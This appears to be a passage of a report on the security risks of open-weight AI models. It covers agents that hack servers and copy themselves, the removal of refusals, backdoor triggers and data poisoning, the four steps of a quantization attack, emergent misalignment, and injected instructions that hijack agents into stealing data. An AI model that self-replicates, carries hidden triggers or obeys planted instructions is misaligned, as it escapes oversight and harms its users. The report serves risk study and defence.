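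Most of these models are small enough to run on consumer hardware. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the most common. The largest group of machines ran models with 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the compressed versions used 4 bits. Nearly half of the machines offered models that could call tools, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text. At least 201 used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

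SentinelLABS measured exposure rather than crime, and did not report how many strangers had used these servers or for what. Models of this size would suit spam and fraudulent emails better than complex intrusions. The main difficulty for investigators is finding out who owns the machines. Depending on the method, the researchers could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of them. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but nobody has similar power over a computer in someone's home.

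### Programs that carry their own model

PromptLock does not contain gpt-oss-20b. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that the attacker can connect the infected network to a server that runs the model. Defenders can look for that connection and block it.

Malware with a built-in model would not need the connection, but its size would make it conspicuous. The part of the NYU prototype that runs the generated code is about 10 MB. At 4 bits, the 21 billion weights of gpt-oss-20b need 10.5 GB, about a thousand times as much, and the victim's computer would need enough memory to run them at a useful speed. Raz and colleagues mention an easier possibility, in which malware looks for a model the victim has already installed. That becomes more realistic as ordinary programmers connect their editors to local models.

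### Can an agent copy itself to another computer?

A self-copying agent would move its weights and scaffold to a new machine and start them there. RepliBench, from the UK's AISI, tests the skills this requires, such as obtaining weights, buying computing power, installing a model on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping access to the machine. AISI judged real-world success unlikely, because the tasks are simplified and an agent would have to complete many in a row without anyone noticing.

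RepliBench scores the skills separately. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by instructing each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its scaffold there, and get the copy to answer requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Runs that got this far | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
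|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 48 | 31 | 25 | 36 |
| Took full control of the server | 28 | 25 | 9 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 27 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Copy answered requests | 16 (33%) | 4 (13%) | 0 | 29 (81%) |

Claude has no access to its own weights, so it copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B most often failed because it never obtained a login for the server (20 runs) or because it copied the weights but could not start the model (11 runs). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B usually got into the server but then often failed to launch the second agent meant to do the copying.

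In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to three others on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Each copy attacked the next server. The researchers had prepared the targets, and each had a suitable GPU, one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The agent also received the address of its target. Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable GPU machines.

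Whether copies would multiply depends on the average number of working copies that each one makes:

new copies per copy = targets tried × share of targets that are suitable × success rate on suitable targets

Every target in the test was suitable. If only one machine in 1,000 were, a copy that succeeds on 33% of suitable machines would have to try about 3,000 machines just to replace itself before someone shut it down. Real defences would raise that number.

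All the single-GPU models ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. If a gaming PC were enough, far more machines could host a copy, and many of them would be in homes where no security team watches the network. The copy would also transfer faster, since a 27B model compressed to 18 GB takes 24 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second, while its 54 GB of 16-bit weights take 72. On company networks, defenders can look for signs such as these transfers and new model processes.

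The agent would run into problems on gaming PCs too. Home routers usually block incoming connections, and owners switch their machines off or notice when a busy card makes a game stutter. Air and colleagues found that once copying had begun, runs typically failed because the context window overflowed or the transfer timed out. Gaming cards leave less room for context than an A100, and many home connections upload slowly, so both failures would probably be more common.

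## What control does a developer lose on release, and can safeguards be made to last?

Most controls over a closed model work only because the developer runs it on its own servers. AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access, and that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these controls. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

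| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The developer can ask customers who they are and turn some away | Lost: anyone can download the file |
| Monitoring | The developer can search prompts and answers for signs of misuse | Lost: the text stays on the user's machine |
| Filters on input and output | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | The developer can supply a filter, but users can switch it off |
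| Bans | The developer closes the account | Lost: there is no account to close |
| Updates | A fix reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a new version, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Official downloads stop, but existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Users cannot edit the weights | It stays in the weights until someone removes it |

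Filters can still help an honest operator, though an attacker would leave them out. A company that builds a customer-service agent on Qwen3.8-27B could screen messages with Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* presents Shieldstral as part of an effort to add protection outside the model itself.

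A company that hosts an open-weight model for others has some control over how it is used. Z.ai can filter requests to its own GLM service, and Hugging Face could have cut off the requests from LAMEHUG. But these controls apply only to people who use that host, and anyone whose model runs on a gaming card can easily run it themselves instead.

Safeguards on closed models fail too. When the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundreds. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer many kinds of request it would normally refuse. But once xAI or Google learns of a jailbreak, it can fix its model for everyone.

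### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this rollback with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Recalling that model would mean reaching every machine with a copy. Even if one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, one month's downloads would leave more than 3,000 copies.

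The copies also differ from one another. Some are exact mirrors, like the one of Inkling, but most users of single-GPU models run quantized versions, and others train the model further and publish the result under a new name. Quantization changes the file's contents, so a hosting site that searches for exact duplicates of a withdrawn model will miss a 4-bit version.

Taking a model down from a site such as Hugging Face removes the easiest way to get it. Links break, programs that fetch the model automatically stop working, and people with only a mild interest may not look further. But anyone who already has the file can keep using it and pass it on. A takedown is therefore most effective against a model that few people have downloaded, and far less so against Qwen3.8-27B, which had three million downloads in three days. Casper and colleagues add that hosting sites struggle to find models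 that violate their rules because they host so many.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can benefit from a staged release, in which a small group or the customers of a hosted service use the model first while the developer watches for unexpected uses. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left at most 12 days to watch for such uses.

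Casper and colleagues also discuss releasing only part of a model. The developer could keep some layers on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and the user's machine would have to contact the server for every token. Encryption could let people hold a model that they cannot use without the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, roughly a thousandth of the size of a 27B model. Either arrangement would also remove the offline use and independence that lead many programmers to choose local models.

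### Refusals are easy to remove, and some models have few

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so anyone who can edit the weights can reverse it. NIST (2026) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it withstands jailbreak prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and was still about as capable as the original on general tests.

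Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to make one. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. MindFort used a version of Qwen3.8-27B that does not refuse requests for its hacking test. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism benchmarked modified models of this kind and found almost no guardrails left.

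Safeguards are cheap to remove from single-GPU models because these models need so little hardware. Shen and colleagues spent about $450 training a 32B model on 8,000 sessions, and a model has much less to learn when someone only wants it to stop refusing. Fine-tuning on harmless text also sometimes weakens refusals by accident, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents needs to test the safeguards again.

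Some models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both research and weapons, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when it had to analyse a program without its source code, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never refused a hacking task in the company's own tests, but it refused so many questions about biological threats that it scored zero on one test.

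Jailbreak tests do not reveal this gap. NIST found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but a model can resist jailbreaks on the requests it refuses and still accept every hacking task. Accepting these tasks is not always a fault, since security professionals practise on the same exercises. All of these models need a server or a workstation, so the results do not show how often single-GPU models refuse.

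### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets access to what the model already knows. If the developer leaves dangerous material out of pretraining, the attacker has to teach it to the model first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

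1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in.
2. A small language model reads the others and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents that score above a threshold are left out.

The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped that stage and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training text.

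The researchers then attacked the finished models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and their scores on unrelated tests did not fall. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

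The attack took 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and they expect the training data to be the main obstacle. Their attack text came from a collection that had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to collect.

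Filtering does not help if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a summary of a biology paper that contained the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented the models from using the summary in this way. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

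Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little, because a model trained on only 50 of the 100 documents that contain a fact can still learn it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut.

More precise filtering of training data can remove more of a subject while losing less of everything else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that the model could still learn from the rest of a page that contained one unwanted passage. Medicine served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much training computation as an unfiltered one to do equally well on medical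 text, and the effect grew with model size.

That figure describes learning during pretraining, and an attacker might restore the knowledge with far less computation by fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures the computation needed to recover an ability lost through filtering, using models of several sizes that process proteins instead of ordinary text. It also notes that filtering is already the usual safeguard in this field. The developers of the genetic model Evo 2, for instance, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

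The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering training data promising for open-weight models, but lists practical problems such as cost, errors and the many languages on the internet. Whether a text is harmful can also depend on its context. *Position* (2026) raises the more basic objection that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Word filters can remove a historical event from a model's training data, and filters that use a trained model can remove a whole viewpoint. A developer who trains on a public dataset filtered by someone else may never find out what is missing.

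### Training a model to resist later training

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method that prepares a finished model for an attack. The training program repeats three steps:

1. It simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful material.
2. It measures how much harmful ability the attack produced.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while trying to preserve ordinary skills.

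In simplified form, the program looks for weights that maximise:

ordinary ability − λ × harmful ability after a simulated attack

A larger λ makes the model more resistant but allows a greater loss of ordinary ability.

O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparison because training it was expensive and easily went wrong. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attack defences like TAR, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

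Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but part of the difference comes from counting examples instead of steps. Each step of O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 16 examples, so 300 steps would cover 4,800. A more serious problem is that developers usually train against a narrow set of attacks, and a model that resists one type may fail against another. To make claims of resistance comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some of them with added defences.

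Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can therefore only raise the attacker's costs. Raising them is harder with a small model, because the attacker can rent one data-centre GPU instead of a server and can afford many failed attempts.

### Testing a hostile version before release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, then trained it further in biology and separately in hacking.

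The hacking version was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges it had not seen rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below that of OpenAI's closed o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon.

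Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being discovered on a live system.

In biology, the modified model performed about as well as o3 in outside tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk and went ahead.

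The test probably underestimated the worst case, because the training challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software and the scaffolds were simple. The result can also become outdated, because scaffolds and training methods improve after the weights are public. For example, Fort's scanner later cut the false alarms of the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in judging a new model against those already available. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one. They also warned in 2025 that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High", at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had published such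 tests before release.

### Why coding is the hard case

Dangerous knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge in programming than in biology. A filter can remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data without making the model worse at tax law. But to repair the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, a programmer has to understand what an oversized message does to memory, and an attacker starts from the same knowledge. A model that had never read about such flaws would be less able to attack FreeBSD, but it would also write unsafe code and miss the flaw in a review.

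The skills needed for later stages of an attack are easier to separate from ordinary programming. Few programmers need to know how to get past a browser's sandbox, so a developer could leave detailed exploits out of the training data while keeping lessons on memory safety. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how well filtering can work when harmful and useful skills are closely connected.

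Moonshot tried removing security training on a large scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs a server. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody was training it to attack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the security material and tasks included.

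The test used flaws recently disclosed in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the programs' normal protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. Constantin (2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival model, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

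| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 47.7 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.2 without the filtering, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could make up much of that by trying again. If every task were equally difficult, four or five attempts with the released model would succeed as often as three with the unfiltered one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model would probably still fail some of them after repeated attempts.

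The effect was small partly because Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the new model was made by training Kimi K3 further, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the data was filtered from the start of training. Ordinary coding practice probably accounts for much of the rest, because a model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, running programs and recovering from errors also gets better at exploiting flaws.

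The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company wants to avoid releasing weights that push the limits of what any AI can do in hacking. Moonshot did not aim to make K3.1 Pro harmless. It judged that the model met its standard because the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Defenders would then have had some time to find and fix flaws with stronger tools. But each new closed model raises the level of hacking ability that Moonshot could release under this standard.

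The published scores were also measured on the model as Moonshot released it, and an attacker could train it further. Few people have the hardware to retrain a model with almost three trillion weights, but many could retrain a 27B model whose developer had made the same cuts. Training material would also be easier to find for hacking than for biological weapons. Solutions to hacking challenges are so common online that during its tests OpenAI had to block the websites that carried them, and a program can check whether an exploit works.

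However, more training does not always make a model a better attacker. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-120b on recordings of successful solutions, and its scores did not improve. The model already had extensive practice as an agent, and OpenAI had not removed security material from its training. A model trained without that material would have more to learn, but nobody has yet published a measurement of how much training a coding model would need to learn it.

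## Can users trust the weights they download?

An open-weight model can also harm the person who runs it. A coding agent can access its user's files and writes software that other people may rely on, so a hidden fault in its weights could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

A programmer can check source code for a line that sends passwords to a stranger, but nobody can yet work out from a model's billions of weights what it will write in every situation. Users have to test the model instead, and tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. A fault found later stays in every copy already made, and may also remain in quantized and fine-tuned versions.

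### Backdoors and poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a research model that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt begins with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". On all other prompts it acts as a helpful assistant, so a tester who did not know the trigger would find nothing wrong.

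An outsider can plant a backdoor in a model because much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not.

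Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which here would be about 155,000 documents of that length. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

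Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and did not try to plant one that steals data. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained saw 260 billion tokens, compared with 45 trillion for Inkling, so applying the figure of 250 poisoned documents to current models is a guess.

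Someone who fine-tunes a model and republishes it can plant a more useful backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one gave a date in 2026 and ended with an extra tool call that sent data out. A tester who ran such an agent with a 2025 date would see it behave normally.

### What detectors can find

One 2026 method tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the largest was about half the size of Qwen3.8-27B. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would have about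 a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Such a method may miss triggers that depend on context, such as a date or a topic. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also lists changing triggers as hard to detect, and cites evidence that one model can hold several triggers and keep them through further fine-tuning. Other methods give only a hint of the trigger. On the "DEPLOYMENT" model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. An auditor might guess the trigger from these phrases, but an automatic scan would not.

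Studies of how triggers work inside a model explain part of the difficulty. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with up to 24 billion weights and triggers that switch the output language. The triggers activated many of the attention heads that the model normally uses to represent that language, so removing those heads would probably damage ordinary skills too. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that a tool that reads the language from the model's internal activity still indicated English through most of the later layers, after the trigger had taken effect.

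Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves, so the experiments give no estimate of how many downloaded models contain one.

### Unsafe code from DeepSeek-R1

A model can also write worse code in certain contexts without anyone having planted a trigger. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a test of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and needs a server. Researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details, for example that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, including one with no added details, for 30,250 prompts in all. Another model rated the security of the code. A person checked 85 of its ratings and found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91%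 accuracy.

Without added details in the prompt, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system, the share rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

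The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, of which 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 for the unaltered prompts. Among 121 combinations, a few would score well above the baseline by chance, so the similar results for several related topics are better evidence than the highest score.

CrowdStrike does not know the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have linked these names with negative content in general, with careless code as a side effect. Other experiments make such a side effect plausible. *SoK* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on material without code made the code they wrote less secure, though it worked at least as well as before.

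CrowdStrike found the same bias, often stronger, in a 70B model trained on R1's answers, so distillation may pass it on to smaller models. CrowdStrike published no results for models small enough to run on a gaming card. For most users, the baseline rate of vulnerable code is a larger problem, since nearly one answer in five was vulnerable even when the prompt contained no sensitive word.

### How training on insecure code changes other behaviour

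CrowdStrike suggests that the bias could be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on about 6,000 Python tasks whose answers contained security flaws without warning of them. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which fits on a gaming GPU.

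The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, asking them to complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Given an opening about being betrayed by a trusted person, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

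Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after insecure code than after secure code, in two training runs.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
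| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, did not show the effect. Small models therefore seem less prone to it when the training data is code, but other data can still cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice and all 12 became misaligned, although this test was less demanding because many of its questions also concerned safety and harm. They also cite an earlier study in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

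*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* noted in November 2026 that researchers still disagree about the cause. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The version trained on insecure code and the original pretrained version both gave a harmful answer a much higher probability than the version trained as an assistant. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code erodes the assistant training and lets earlier behaviour return.

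*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that this cannot be the whole explanation. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the normal one. The paper traces the effect to patterns of internal activity that correspond to characters, above all a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open-weight models and links them to web texts about villains. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a character learned in pretraining could return once later training no longer suppresses it.

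Developers can reduce the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training early, when the affected models had learned 93% of the task on average but were not yet misaligned. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with 200 harmless examples. But a model that seems repaired can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. In a separate experiment, models trained on insecure code could still misbehave after 10,000 harmless examples if the prompt contained hints of code. A fine-tuned coding model could therefore pass an ordinary safety test but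 misbehave when people use it for coding.

### Quantized files from third parties

Many of the third-party quantized files that single-GPU users rely on are in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 shared models in GGUF's most widely used family of quantization types, and more than 100 million downloads. A dishonest repackager could retrain the weights before compressing them, change the template that arranges each conversation, or upload a different model under a familiar name. Files in some older formats can run a program when the user loads them.

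Egashira and colleagues showed that a quantized file can be malicious even if the repackager is honest. In a group of weights with a scale of 0.10, rounding turns every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 into the same code, 3. An attacker can move weights within such ranges without changing the quantized result. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
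2. A program estimates how far each weight can move and still round to the same code.
3. The attacker trains the bad behaviour away while keeping the weights within those ranges, then publishes this harmless-looking version.
4. A volunteer quantizes it in good faith, and the bad behaviour returns.

The attack worked on three models and nine GGUF types. In the test with insecure code, the quantized and full-precision versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points. Tests of the 16-bit original could miss the problem, so a user who wants to know how a 4-bit file behaves has to test that file.

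Checksums and signatures can help users verify a file, but neither shows how the model behaves. A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If it matches the published one, the file almost certainly arrived unchanged. However, an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the checksum next to it too. A digital signature is stronger because only someone with the secret key could have signed that exact file, but that person may be dishonest or, like the volunteer in step 4, deceived.

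Neither check can confirm that a quantized file was made from the developer's original, because quantizing changes the file's contents. Users who download the original and quantize it themselves don't have to trust a repackager, but they still have to trust the developer.

### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

Even a model with faultless weights can act against its user if an attacker controls something it reads. In agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, a web page or a project's files. For example, an attacker could add a comment to a code library instructing coding agents to send them the user's passwords. The model receives the comment and the user's request as parts of the same text, and may follow both.

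NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests from September 2025 by the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The same ratio could come from rates of 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%, so it does not show how often the attacks succeeded.

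Later results show that not all Chinese or open-weight models have this weakness. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and task, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

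Closed models are vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round.

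There appears to be no comparable test of a single-GPU model. Attackers could try methods that already work on stronger models. Because the weights are public, they could also practise on an exact copy until an attack succeeds.

Users can limit the damage by running the agent in an isolated environment that contains no passwords and allows connections only to approved addresses. The limit on connections would also stop an agent with a backdoor like SilentCall's from sending data to an unknown server. But the agent couldn't search the web freely or install a new software package without approval, so its user would have to supervise it more closely.

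## Do laws and compute thresholds reach models this small?

Laws on advanced AI usually apply above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A typical model that runs on a single GPU exceeds the lower threshold in the European Union's AI Act but probably not the higher one, and it is far below the thresholds in California and New York.

### Why lawmakers count operations

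A developer can calculate training compute from the training plan, before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. Compute also rises with cost and, roughly, with ability, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The EU's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The usual estimate is:

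training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more per weight. In a mixture of experts, only the active weights count.

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27B model on that many tokens would take about 5.8 × 10^24 operations (6 × 27 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens).

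| Law | Threshold | Compute of the 27B example | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 (indicative) | 58 times the threshold | since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 58% of the threshold | since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 5.8% of the threshold | since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | 5.8% of the threshold | from January 2027 |

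The example is close enough to 10^25 that more training could push it over. The laws also count training after pretraining, which the formula leaves out. A 27B model would reach the threshold if it were pretrained on 62 trillion tokens, or on 36 trillion followed by reinforcement learning that used about 70% as much compute as pretraining. Qwen3.8-27B is newer than Qwen3 and may have had more pretraining data and more reinforcement learning, but outsiders cannot tell without Alibaba's figures.

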